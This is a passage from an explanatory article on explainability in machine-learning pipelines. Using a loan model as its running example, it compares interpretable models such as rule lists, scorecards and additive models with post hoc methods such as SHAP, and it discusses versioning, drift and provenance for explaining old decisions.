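# Explainability by design and post hoc explanation in machine-learning operations pipelines

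## Machine-learning pipelines and the explanations they produce

A machine-learning model is a computer program that works out a rule from past examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Lenders use such models to decide who gets credit, and a person who is turned down may reasonably want to know why. Developers can make an answer possible in two broad ways. They can build an interpretable model, such as a short decision tree, whose structure a person can read to see how it reaches an output. Or they can build a model too complicated to read and run a separate computation on it afterwards to produce a post hoc explanation of its behaviour. "Explainability by design" means planning for explanation from the start, though authors use the phrase in three senses.

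Both approaches have to work inside a machine-learning operations (MLOps) pipeline, the automated sequence that prepares data, then trains, tests, releases, monitors and retrains a model. Every run produces artefacts, which are files and records such as the trained model, a test report or a stored explanation. A lender's ability to explain an old decision depends heavily on which artefacts it kept.

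There is no agreed way to divide a pipeline into stages. In their survey *MLOps Spanning Whole Machine Learning Life Cycle*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) list eight steps, from requirements to monitoring, and note that the field has no standard notation for them. Google Cloud's guide for engineers, *MLOps*, also has eight steps, but it starts from data extraction and splits testing in two. The two lists differ mostly in labelling. More relevant here, the survey includes "model explanation" as one of five kinds of monitoring, at the end of the process, when a team has already chosen its model and decided what to keep.

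### One loan model, stage by stage

An online lender might use a model to estimate a personal-loan applicant's probability of default from what it knows about them, and refuse anyone whose probability is above a set threshold. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), an expert study of explanations under European data-protection law, uses a similar scenario, in which a bank grants credit when the risk score is below 0.5. Amed, Chan and Banerjee (2025) give an unusually full account of the machinery around the model in *PDx*. They built a lending pipeline and tested it on three sets of loans, the largest from Lending Club, a US online lender, with start dates between July 2015 and December 2018. They simulated the "live" phase by feeding past loans to the models in date order.

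The work starts with data preparation. The Lending Club data have 150 features, or input columns, for each loan. Amed and colleagues converted dates into day counts, removed columns that could leak information about the future, filled missing values with zeros while flagging each gap in a separate column, and merged rare categories into "Others". They also standardised the numbers, which usually means subtracting the training data's average and dividing by its standard deviation. This step matters for explanation because the same raw value can become a different model input when the training data change. If the average income in the training data is $60,000, with a standard deviation of $20,000, an applicant earning $40,000 enters the model as −1. If next year's training data average $70,000 with the same spread, the same applicant enters as −1.5. It is therefore worth keeping the prepared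 dataset, the code that prepared it, and the constants that the code computed.

Some lenders keep computed features in a feature store, a central repository that supplies both training and live decisions. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a credit-scoring system for small Malaysian businesses. The system gives each stored feature a timestamp and a version, so that it calculates the feature for a new applicant the same way as it did for the historical data.

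The outcome to predict also needs a definition. For the Lending Club loans, default meant falling 90 days behind within twelve months of the start date. The lender therefore can't fully label a loan until it is a year old, so even a new model is trained on data from borrowers who took out their loans at least a year earlier.

Training fits the model to the prepared data. Amed and colleagues trained four kinds of model: logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features, turned into a probability), random forest (the combined scores of many decision trees), XGBoost (trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it) and a neural network. For each model, they searched for good hyperparameters (settings that stay fixed during training, such as the number of trees). They logged each run's version, parameters, metrics and artefacts in MLflow, an open-source tracking tool.

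That log is hard to replace. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) contrasts it with the build log of ordinary software, which an engineer can in principle regenerate by running the build again. Training involves randomness, so a second run may produce a different model, and the original log is the only authoritative record of how the first was produced. This matters most for large neural networks. A small model for tabular data will often come out identical when retrained with the same random seed and software, but the person retraining it can learn which seed, software and data to use only from the log.

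In testing, the team scores the candidates on loans they have not seen. Amed and colleagues used loans from a later period than the training data, which is a harder and more realistic test than holding back a random sample from the same months. Their main measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen good borrower, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. On the Lending Club loans, XGBoost scored 0.687 and logistic regression, which is far easier to read, scored 0.682. On US small-business loans the gap was much larger, with XGBoost at 0.936 and logistic regression at 0.748. A gap of that size gives a lender an obvious motive to accept an opaque model. The artefact from this stage is a test report. Google Cloud recommends that the report compare the new model with the one in service and cover performance on separate segments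 of the data, since a good average can hide a bad result for one region.

The winning model then goes into a model registry, the catalogue that holds each version of a model with its metadata and release status. In MLflow's registry, each model has a name, and each version has a number, which increases by one with each addition, and a link to the run that produced it. Teams can attach tags, for example to show that a version has passed its checks. Amed and colleagues also packaged the winning model as a Docker image, which bundles the model with the software it needs to run. This is a sensible precaution because a model file alone may not load, or may behave differently, under a newer version of its library.

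At release, the registered model starts handling real applications. The pipeline in *AI-BAAM* begins with a canary deployment, which sends the new version a small fraction of live traffic before the full rollout. The deployment record should show which version served which applications and when. MLflow lets a team give a version an alias such as "champion" and point its production system at the alias; to switch models, the team moves the alias to another version. If the decision log records only that "champion" refused an application, anyone who looks up the alias after the next switch will find the wrong model.

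### Drift and retraining

Once the model is live, the lender has to watch for drift, which *Towards an MLOps Architecture for XAI in Industrial Applications* (Faubel, Woudsma and colleagues, 2023) divides into two kinds. Data drift is a change over time in the inputs. For example, if the lender advertises to students, the typical applicant may become younger and have a shorter credit history. Concept drift is a change in the relationship the model learned between inputs and outcomes, as when a recession makes a given level of debt riskier.

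A lender can't immediately measure how well a loan model is doing, because borrowers may take a year to default. Monitoring systems therefore also track the distribution of incoming applications and raise an alert when it changes. The logs and drift statistics from this stage are artefacts as well, and they may later be the only evidence of why the lender replaced a model.

An alert can trigger retraining. Other triggers, according to Google Cloud, include a schedule, new labelled data, a measured drop in performance and a manual request. How often models are retrained varies widely. *AI-BAAM* gives annual retraining as its example of a schedule. When a retrained "challenger" consistently beats the current champion, the system notifies bank officers, who review the results and promote the challenger. Amed and colleagues prepared new challengers before each simulated month, either by adding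 recent loans to the old training set or by moving the training window forward and dropping the oldest loans.

In their experiment, seven different models served as champion over twelve simulated months of Lending Club applications. All seven were XGBoost models, but on Indian two-wheeler loans XGBoost replaced a random forest after one month, so the type of model can change too. Updating the models improved performance modestly. Without updates, the original Lending Club model's AUC fell from 0.697 in the first month to 0.679 in the twelfth, while the updated champion reached 0.701. On the two-wheeler loans, the original model's AUC fell from 0.657 to 0.599. Lenders therefore have good reason to keep retraining, and each time they do, the model that made earlier decisions goes out of service.

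### Why code, data and model each need a version

For ordinary software, a version of the source code is nearly all anyone needs to rebuild the program. DevOps, the set of practices that software teams use to build and release programs continuously, developed on that basis. *MLOps Challenges in Multi-Organization Setup* (2021) argued that machine learning also requires keeping the training datasets, the models, and the monitored outputs under control.

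The loan pipeline shows why the code, data and model file can't replace one another. Running the same training code on another month's loans produces a different model, as happened repeatedly in the Lending Club experiment. Changing how the code fills in missing values also changes the model, even if the loans stay the same. Randomness in training may change the result even when the code and data are both unchanged, so the lender needs the finished model file as well as the code and data.

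*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes DVC, a tool that works alongside Git, the standard system for tracking changes to code. DVC stores each large file under an address computed from the file's contents, so each saved state of the code identifies the exact bytes of every dataset used with it. A metadata store of the kind Google Cloud recommends adds who or what ran the pipeline, when, with which parameters, and where each step put its output. Together, these records form the model's provenance, the account of the data, people and steps that led to it.

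A lender's provenance depends on what its staff chose to log. MLflow's documentation describes the link from a model version back to its run as "enabling full reproducibility", which is true only if the run recorded everything needed to reproduce the model. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) finds that the common tracking tools handle dataset versions, model versions and hyperparameters, but are not built to capture preprocessing steps or the choice of features. In the income example above, this missing information accounts for the difference between −1 and −1.5.

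### Global and local explanations

People who ask for an explanation of the loan model may want a global explanation, which describes how the model behaves overall, or a local explanation, which identifies what drove one particular output. For example, a global explanation might show that the ratio of debt to income has the most influence on the score across all applicants. Only a local explanation would show that a particular applicant with very little debt was denied the loan because of two recent missed payments.

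In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) write that developers, validators and regulators care more about global explanations, while individual customers care more about local ones. This is roughly right. A developer wants to know whether the model relies on a feature it should ignore, and whether that reliance is changing. Amed and colleagues looked for this kind of change by comparing models with SHAP, a family of methods that assign each feature a number for its contribution to an output. They found that both the number of variables and their ranking had changed between the first month's model and the one in service at the end of the year.

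Auditors fit the scheme less well because they examine individual cases as well as the overall picture they need to judge whether the model is sound. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) examines a system that blocks suspicious payments, where compliance officers and regulators need to reconstruct the reasoning behind any single blocking decision later. Loan auditors have the same need, often for older decisions.

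The loan officer works on one application at a time, usually one that the automated process has set aside for review. *CredWise* (2026), a design for credit-risk software, observes that a default probability alone may not be enough for a decision, and leaves the final decision to a human reviewer. A useful explanation for this reviewer is local, quick to read and easy to check against the file. If the score depends on a missed payment that the applicant has since shown to be a bank's mistake, the officer can overrule the score.

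US law requires lenders who refuse an applicant credit to send an adverse action notice listing the "principal reasons" for the refusal. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) read the rules as requiring those reasons to reflect the model's actual basis for the decision. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The notice is meant partly to help applicants see where they fell short or spot an error in their records.

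A developer's explanation will not work for a bank's client. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) points out that a list of aggregate model weights means little to such a client and may not match the original model. Applicants tend to ask why they did not get the result they expected. Faubel and colleagues suggest answering such questions with a counterfactual, a small change to the input that would have produced the other outcome. In a mortgage example from Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the bank would have approved the loan if the customer's average debt had been 15% lower.

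### The question eighteen months later

All of this is manageable on the day of the decision, when the model is running and the applicant's data are at hand. But an applicant may write eighteen months after being refused to ask why, perhaps after finding an error in an old credit report. By then the lender may have retrained the model four times, which is slow compared with the Lending Club experiment, and have a fifth version in service.

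To explain accurately why it refused a loan, a lender needs the model that made the decision, the applicant's figures as they stood at the time, and the steps the pipeline then used to prepare them. If the model is opaque, the lender also needs the explainer, which is the program, with its settings and reference data, that computes the post hoc explanation. The current model had no part in the decision, so running the old application through it might give different reasons or approve the loan. A saved copy of the original notice would show what the lender told the applicant, but nobody could check it against the model without these other records.

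## Three meanings of explainability by design

Authors use the phrase "explainability by design" for at least three ways a lender can prepare for such a letter. The lender can choose a model that people can read. It can build the whole decision system, including the model, to answer questions agreed in advance. Or it can keep an opaque model and have the pipeline produce and store explanations every time it trains a new version. These projects have different costs, and a lender can finish any one of them without starting the other two.

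### Choosing an interpretable model

Machine-learning researchers mostly apply the term to the model itself. In *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, Molnar gives the example of training a logistic regression instead of a random forest. The design decision is the choice of a training algorithm that searches only among models of a readable form. *Black Box Explanation vs Explanation by Design*, an online reference entry, describes the same decision as replacing an obscure model with a transparent one.

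*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a test that also works for loan models, which is that the readable parts must be used in the computation, so that changing them changes the output. Halving the coefficient on missed payments in a logistic regression changes applicants' scores, while halving the number for missed payments in a saved SHAP report does not. Someone must already have judged the parts readable before the test is applied, since any single weight in a large neural network is also used in the computation.

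Authors disagree about how broadly this sense applies. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) includes complex neural networks, provided they compute the explanation in the same process as the decision. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reserves "inherently interpretable" for models that are interpretable without special intervention.

SE-ML, a project that catalogues good engineering practice for teams building machine-learning software, recommends in *Employ Interpretable Models When Possible* that teams use an interpretable model whenever its performance is competitive, even if it is slightly worse. In the experiment by Amed and colleagues, this advice would favour logistic regression for the Lending Club loans, where it nearly matched XGBoost, but probably not for the small-business loans.

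### Building a system that answers specified questions

In *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022) start from the observation that a model is usually one part of a much longer process. They argue that knowing which input drove a model's recommendation may help a data engineer but is unlikely to help a layperson understand the decision or do anything about it. They modelled the name "explainability by design" on "privacy by design", the principle that engineers should build data protection into a system from the start.

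*Explainability by design* (Moreau and Huynh, 2022) lists the kinds of question such a system should answer: whether the user consented to the processing of their data, how the organisation checked the model before deployment, which factors influenced the decision, and what someone could do to correct the data. Only the question about factors might require looking inside the model.

The methodology has three phases. In requirement analysis, a domain expert, who may be a lawyer, works out which explanations the law or the business requires. For each one, the expert specifies at least the minimum content and some example wording. In the credit-card case, one requirement from European data-protection law is that the applicant must learn that the decision was automated and which main data points went into it. The example wording mentions the information in the application and a score from a credit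 referencing agency.

Technical design, the phase that Huynh and colleagues describe in detail, turns those requirements into software. A data engineer first writes provenance templates, which are small patterns with blanks. One template, for example, links some electoral-roll record to the data provider it came from. When the bank's application decides a case, it logs the values that belong in the blanks. The completed templates are then joined into a graph in PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard for describing where information came from. PROV has three core types: entities, such as a credit record; activities, such as calculating a score; and agents, which are the people, organisations or programs responsible.

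The engineer then writes queries over this graph. A typical query starts at the decision, follows the links backwards and collects every credit record the decision derives from. An "explanation plan" puts the results into a sentence whose grammar the engineer defined in advance, such as one telling the applicant that a late payment affected their credit score. A dictionary adapts the wording to the audience, so that "your credit score" becomes "the borrower's credit score" for call-centre staff. Huynh and colleagues chose not to use generative AI for this step because a legally required explanation must not mislead, and these models sometimes produce false statements.

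A separate program, the Explanation Assistant, runs alongside the bank's application. It stores the logged values and produces sentences on request. In validation, the last phase, the people responsible for the application judge whether the explanations suit their audience and meet the original requirements.

The application logs the facts when it makes the decision, so the bank can request the sentences for an enquiry eighteen months later without running the model again. But the Explanation Assistant can't retrieve a fact that nobody put into a template.

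### What two hours per sentence includes

The team tried the technical phase on two cases. In one, a bank refuses a credit-card application after obtaining a report from a credit referencing agency. In the other, a local education authority allocates school places by matching parents' preferences with each school's ranking criteria, and parents who miss their first choice want to know why. A credit referencing agency and an education authority helped create the scenarios but couldn't share personal data, so the team simulated both decision processes with fictitious applicants.

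| | Credit card | School places |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations required | 7 | 4 |
| Sentences to produce | 34 | 12 |
| Provenance templates | 11 | 7 |
| Explanation plans | 22 | 11 |
| Estimated development time | 29.6 person-days | 3.2 person-days |
| Time per sentence | 6.5 hours | 2 hours |

The credit-card work took longer per sentence partly because it began before the Explanation Assistant was ready, so its total includes some of the time spent building that program. The school case reused the finished program and the two audience profiles, with changes to the profiles such as "guardian" for "borrower".

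Huynh and colleagues consider two hours the more representative figure, and even an upper bound, since they had no graphical tools to speed up the work. That seems optimistic. The three engineers co-wrote the paper and knew the method intimately. The team estimated the hours afterwards from the dates of the first and last changes to the files and the share of working time each engineer gave to the project. The figure excludes the legal expert's analysis, the validation, and connecting the Explanation Assistant to a real application, which could take considerable work in an old banking system. The engineers also had to revise earlier work on 13 occasions, 7 of which involved two of them. Two hours is a reasonable estimate for an experienced team to add a sentence once everything else is in place.

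Eight people from the credit referencing agency and four from a school admissions team gave feedback on the explanations and were very positive about their usefulness. The twelve included no refused applicants or disappointed parents.

Huynh and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limitation, which is that the method does not explain how the model works internally. In their published example, the query finds the credit records that went into the decision, and the applicant then reads that those records "impacted" the score. But a record can go into a calculation and make almost no difference to the result. A lender that needs the principal reasons for a refusal would still have to get them from an interpretable model or an explainer. Huynh and colleagues suggest adding the output of SHAP or LIME (a method that fits a simple model to an opaque model's outputs near one input) to the provenance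 graph, so that a query could pick out the influential records.

Other software engineers use similar methods without the provenance graph. For *How Can We Develop Explainable Systems?*, Chazette, Klünder and colleagues (2022) reviewed 79 papers, interviewed 19 practitioners and arrived at six activities: defining a vision, analysing stakeholders, analysing the back end, weighing trade-offs, designing the explanations and evaluating them. The practitioners thought the process was workable, but they judged it from an exercise about a fictitious self-driving-car company. The activities cover requirements, design and evaluation, but not the later stage when a lender starts replacing its models.

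### Storing explanations at every training run

The third use of the phrase comes from MLOps practice. SE-ML's *Produce Explainability Artifacts as First-Class Training Outputs* defines explainability by design as treating explanation outputs as a required, versioned artefact of the training pipeline. It applies even when a team has good reason to use an opaque model. After each run, the pipeline should store four things:

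- **Global feature importance plots**, which show the features that drive predictions across the whole dataset, for example SHAP summary plots.
- **Dependence plots**, which show how the output changes as one feature changes.
- **Per-segment analysis**, which breaks feature importance down by population subgroup and can reveal that the model treats, say, younger borrowers differently.
- **Example-based explanations**, which pair typical correct and incorrect predictions with a local explanation of each.

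The pipeline produces these plots automatically, and the team links them to the model's version in the registry. A run without any plots counts as incomplete, as would a run without performance metrics. When a new version performs worse than the last, developers can compare the two sets of plots to see which features have gained or lost influence. SE-ML gives sensible reasons for the practice but no measurements of how much effort it takes or how often it helps.

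The idea predates this use of the phrase. KDnuggets' *Explainable and Reproducible Machine Learning Model Development with DALEX and Neptune* (2020) showed how to save interactive explanation charts for every training run. It also showed how to save the explainers, which SE-ML's list does not require. SE-ML's *Insights into Recent Engineering Practices for Machine Learning* bases its recommendation to use summary and dependence plots on Welsch and Kowalczyk's *Designing Explainable Predictive Machine Learning Artifacts* (2023), which demonstrated its method by predicting Airbnb prices. That paper uses "artifact" to mean the whole prediction application, whereas SE-ML uses it to mean a file stored beside the model.

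These four artefacts would be of limited use to the refused applicant, because the pipeline creates them during training, before that person has applied. SE-ML's *Engineering best practices for Machine Learning* lists logging each live prediction with its inputs and model version as a separate practice.

### Where the explanation comes from, and whether anyone planned it

Much of the confusion over these terms comes from mixing two questions. The first is whether an explanation comes from the model's own structure or from a second computation. The second is whether the model's user, such as a lender, planned to produce the explanation or improvised it after somebody complained.

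SE-ML mixes two meanings of "post hoc". It uses the term to mean improvised when it objects that teams often treat explainability as a "post-hoc concern", added when needed. Yet the plots it recommends come from SHAP and LIME, which are post hoc methods in the technical sense. *XAIport* (2024), a framework for bringing explanation into MLOps earlier, also mixes the two meanings. It introduces post hoc methods as those that explain already-trained models, then contrasts early adoption with the habit of treating explanation as a "post-hoc activity". A reader could easily and wrongly conclude that anyone who uses SHAP has left explanation until last.

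Post hoc methods can also be planned before a model is trained. *Transparent AI* (2025) places the choice between interpretable models and post hoc methods in the design phase. *MQG4AI Towards Responsible High-risk AI* (2025), a template for planning high-risk systems, covers both kinds of explanation, but notes that work on the model and work on the explanation are more closely linked when the model is interpretable.

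The two questions give four combinations, all of which could occur at a lender:

| | Planned | Improvised |
|---|---|---|
| **The model supplies the explanation** | The lender chooses a short scorecard and stores the points that each applicant gained or lost on each feature. | The lender uses logistic regression because it is quick to train. After a complaint, an analyst looks up the coefficients and works out the reasons by hand. |
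| **A second computation supplies the explanation** | The lender uses XGBoost. The pipeline runs SHAP on every refusal and stores the result with the explainer's settings. | The lender uses XGBoost and stores no explanations. After a complaint, an analyst runs SHAP on whatever data are available. |

A lender that chooses an interpretable model belongs in the top row of the table, but not necessarily in the "planned" column. SE-ML's practice belongs in the "planned" column and, when the model is opaque, in the bottom row. The system that Huynh and colleagues designed also belongs in the "planned" column, but the table doesn't cover much of what it explains, such as who supplied a credit record, because that isn't about the model.

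Improvising an explanation is riskier with an opaque model. Two analysts who look up the coefficients of the same logistic regression will find the same numbers, but if they run SHAP on an opaque model, they may get different results if they choose different background data (the reference examples SHAP compares an applicant with).

### "Post hoc" means after training

"Post hoc" usually means after training, though people often take it to mean after deployment. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025), which covers clinical decision support, defines post hoc methods as those applied after training without altering the model. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) similarly refers to analysis of an existing model.

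An explanation can be post hoc even if the model is never deployed. Suppose a lender's developers train a model, then run SHAP on it and find that it relies on a column recording debt-collection calls, which happen only after a borrower has fallen behind, so they discard the model. This is an ordinary use of post hoc methods. Lin's *How can we provide post-hoc explanations for black-box AI models?* includes error analysis and sense-checking during development among the reasons for explaining a model.

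*Human-aligned Deep Learning* instead describes post hoc explanations as those generated after the model has made a decision. This timing doesn't distinguish them from explainability by design, because any explanation of a particular decision comes after it, including one that an analyst reads from an interpretable model.

A more pointed definition comes from *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), which criticises such explanations as approximations from a mechanism with "no formal connection to the original model". This is too sweeping. Molnar gives a counterexample in linear regression, where a feature's contribution to a prediction, compared with the average case, is

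contribution = coefficient × (applicant's value − average value).

If a model adds 40 risk points for each unit of debt-to-income ratio, an applicant with a ratio of 0.5 scores 8 points more on that feature than one at the average of 0.3. These contributions are Shapley values, the quantities on which SHAP is based. A method usually classed as post hoc can therefore restate the model's own sum exactly. The result still depends on which average is used, and the coefficients alone do not determine that. Molnar concludes that the line between "by design" and "post hoc" is blurry. Knowing whether an explanation method approximates the model, and which reference data it needs, is more useful to a lender than knowing which label applies.

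### Three difficult cases

A lender that trains an XGBoost model every month and logs SHAP plots with each version has post hoc explanations. It also has explainability by design as SE-ML uses the phrase, but not as Molnar would use it. Huynh and colleagues would ask which question the plots answer and for whom. The lender therefore tells a regulator very little by calling its system "explainable by design" unless it says which sense it means.

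Suppose instead that the lender uses a logistic regression with 400 engineered features, meaning inputs that developers computed from the raw data, such as the logarithm of one month's card spending divided by the yearly average. This model may not be interpretable, though many people would call it that because of its type. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, explains why by separating three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand how the training procedure behaves, for instance that it will settle on a unique solution.

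With 400 features, the regression is no longer simulatable in practice. If the features are heavily engineered, it isn't decomposable either, since few people could say what a coefficient on that spending ratio means. It then keeps only its algorithmic transparency, which is little help to an applicant. Lipton adds that even familiar-looking coefficients can be fragile. In a model of flu risk, the sign of the coefficient on vaccination may depend on whether the features include old age, infancy and weak immunity. He suggests that a large enough linear model may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

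Molnar is more forgiving and would call such a model partly interpretable, because an analyst can still examine one coefficient at a time. This seems fair when the features are plain, such as the number of missed payments. The lender can list the few features that raised an applicant's risk score the most, even though nobody can take in the whole model. If the features were obscure, the list would be just as accurate, but the applicant couldn't use it. A model with obscure features meets the test of lying on the computation path but not the definition of an interpretable model, which requires that a person can read it.

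The last lender does have a readable model, a scorecard of eight plain features, but it overwrites the file each time it retrains. When the letter arrives after eighteen months, an analyst can explain the current scorecard but not how the old one scored the application. The lender could have avoided this by following SE-ML's *Use Versioning for Data, Model, Configurations and Training Scripts*.

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) raises the same difficulty for post hoc explanations, arguing that they describe only the current version of a system and can't show how its behaviour has changed since the last update. This is true of a single explanation, but a team that keeps its old models or their explanations can compare them, as Amed and colleagues did with SHAP results from the beginning and end of the year. Readable models have the same weakness when their owners discard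 old versions. To answer this letter, the lender would have been better off with an opaque model if it had kept every version, along with the applicant's inputs and the explainer.

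## Models that are interpretable by construction

A lender that has kept the old model and the applicant's figures can most easily answer a letter about the decision if the model was interpretable from the start. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that interpretability has no all-purpose definition. It usually means restricting the model's form to suit the application, for example by limiting the number of terms or requiring that predicted risk never falls as debt rises. Such restrictions often make training harder.

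### Rule lists and decision trees

A rule list is a series of if-then statements. The reader starts at the top and stops at the first one that applies. Rudin prints a complete example, which an algorithm called CORELS produced from data on reoffending in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
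3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

These rules are the whole model, so the explanation for a 30-year-old with five prior offences is rule 3. A reader can also see that a 19-year-old man with no record gets a worse prediction than a woman of the same age and record, and can object to the use of sex.

The list looks like somebody's rule of thumb, but CORELS searched for the list with the lowest value of

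share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

The constant λ is the penalty for each rule in a list. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. Checking every possible list would take too long, so CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out large groups of lists at once. It solved the Florida problem in under a minute.

Each path through a decision tree, from the top to an end point, or leaf, is a rule. Older algorithms such as CART, from 1984, are greedy, meaning they pick the split that looks best at each step without considering how it affects later ones. Rudin warns that greedy methods might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites comparisons in which the best possible trees outperform greedy ones by one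 or two percentage points on average, and by as much as ten on some datasets.

Finding the best tree can be slow, especially with hundreds of features. Babbar and colleagues noticed that greedy choices are most harmful near the top of a tree. Their algorithm, SPLIT, therefore searches thoroughly for the first few levels and greedily below them, and can then replace the greedy branches with optimal ones. On a bike-rental dataset, it took about 10 seconds, compared with about 1,000 for an established optimal method, and lost almost no accuracy.

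### Scorecards

A scorecard gives points for facts about a person and adds them up. Mathematically, it is a linear model with few terms and whole-number coefficients. Rudin's example has five items and predicts arrest within three years of release from prison or jail. Someone aged 18 to 24 at release gets one point and someone aged 40 or over loses one, while the other three items add points for prior arrests. A second table converts the total into a risk:

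| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk of arrest** | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 20-year-old with no prior arrests scores 1 and has a predicted risk of 50%, while a 45-year-old with no prior arrests scores −1 and has a predicted risk of 11.9%. The model calculates risk by setting the log-odds equal to the score minus 1. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that something happens to the probability that it doesn't.

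Rudin says that the obvious way to make a scorecard, training a logistic regression and rounding its coefficients, tends to give inaccurate models. For example, rounding would turn coefficients of 0.4 and 0.6 into 0 and 1, which would remove one of two features that had fairly similar weights. RiskSLIM, the algorithm behind the example, searches directly among whole-number coefficients from −10 to 10 and penalizes each item it uses. This takes a few minutes with a moderate number of features, whereas one of Rudin's collaborators had spent months trying to build a scorecard by hand.

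### Additive models

On a scorecard, risk can jump on a person's fortieth birthday. A generalised additive model, a type that the statisticians Hastie and Tibshirani introduced in the 1980s, can replace the points with a curve for each feature. For loan defaults, the model is

log-odds of default = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ) + optional pairwise terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here β₀ is a constant called the intercept, and each function f turns the value of one feature, x, into a contribution. Suppose the intercept is −2.0 and an applicant's debt contributes 0.8, a short credit history 0.5 and income −0.3. Then

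log-odds = −2.0 + 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.3 = −1.0

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^1.0) ≈ 27%.

An analyst can read the reasons from the sum. Debt raised the risk most, the short history also raised it, and income lowered it. Without the debt contribution, the log-odds would be −1.8 and the probability 14%. The contributions add in log-odds, so debt's 0.8 does not always raise the probability by the same number of percentage points. For a much safer applicant, with log-odds of −4.0 before debt, the same contribution would raise the probability only from 1.8% to 3.9%.

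The explainable boosting machine is a modern version that learns each curve from many small decision trees. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), a study of ground movement, describes the training steps. The model starts with the same prediction for every case. The algorithm fits a small tree to the remaining errors using a single feature, adds a small fraction of that tree's output to the model, and repeats the step with the next feature. It cycles through the features many times. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) explains that the small steps keep the order of the features from mattering much, and cites tests in which these models performed about as well as XGBoost.

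The finished model can be readable even if it contains many trees. Each tree in the main part uses only one feature, so all the trees for debt add up to a single curve. Trees in an ordinary XGBoost model mix features, so they don't add up to one curve per feature.

The pairwise terms can show interactions that single-feature curves can't, such as heavy debt being especially risky for someone with a short credit history. After fitting the curves, the algorithm ranks pairs of features by how well they would explain the remaining errors. The 150 Lending Club features would make 11,175 pairs, so a readable model can keep only a few. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025), which applies the method to satellite images of storm clouds, describes choosing the number by cross-validation, or repeated tests on held-back parts of the training data. Terms for three features are also possible, but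 *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes that the global explanations don't display them, so a lender that added them would have charts that left out part of its model.

Pairwise terms also make the reasons for a prediction less clear-cut. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) notes that there may be more than one way to divide a prediction into effects. If a debt-and-history term adds 0.2 to an applicant's log-odds, a developer could move part of it into the debt curve without changing the prediction, and debt would then look like a bigger reason for the refusal. Explainable boosting machines fix the division with a step called purification, which *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) describes. They also shift each curve so that its average contribution is zero. A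 contribution of 0.8 for debt therefore means 0.8 more than the average in the training data.

An expert may understand a model's curve and still think it is wrong. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) proposes first training the most accurate additive model, then removing or adding terms on expert advice, even if this makes the model somewhat less accurate.

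### What monotonicity costs

A credit expert might reject a model in which predicted risk sometimes falls as debt rises. A monotonicity constraint prevents this by allowing predicted risk to move in only one direction as a feature increases. Before training, the developer chooses which features to constrain and in which direction, and the algorithm restricts its splits and leaf values to match.

*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) compares models trained with and without monotonicity constraints on five public credit datasets, using XGBoost and two similar libraries. Koklev chose each constraint's direction using economic reasoning, earlier research and the training data, and left a feature unconstrained when the evidence was mixed. The table gives the average relative loss across the three libraries. The Brier score is the average squared difference between predicted probabilities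 and actual outcomes, so it reflects the accuracy of the probabilities as well as the ranking.

| Dataset | Training cases | Features constrained | Loss in AUC | Worsening of Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
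| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

Koklev concludes that constraints barely reduce model performance on large loan portfolios. The Lending Club result is weak support, since only three features had constraints. Give Me Some Credit is better evidence because the constraints covered most of its features. With constraints, the Polish models still ranked companies fairly well, but their predicted probabilities became noticeably less accurate, which would matter to a lender that uses them to set interest rates. The German test set has only 300 loans, too few to show whether the constraints helped or hurt.

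A monotone XGBoost model is still opaque. An analyst reviewing a refused application would know that extra debt never lowered the predicted risk, but not how much the applicant's debt contributed to the refusal.

### Concept bottleneck models

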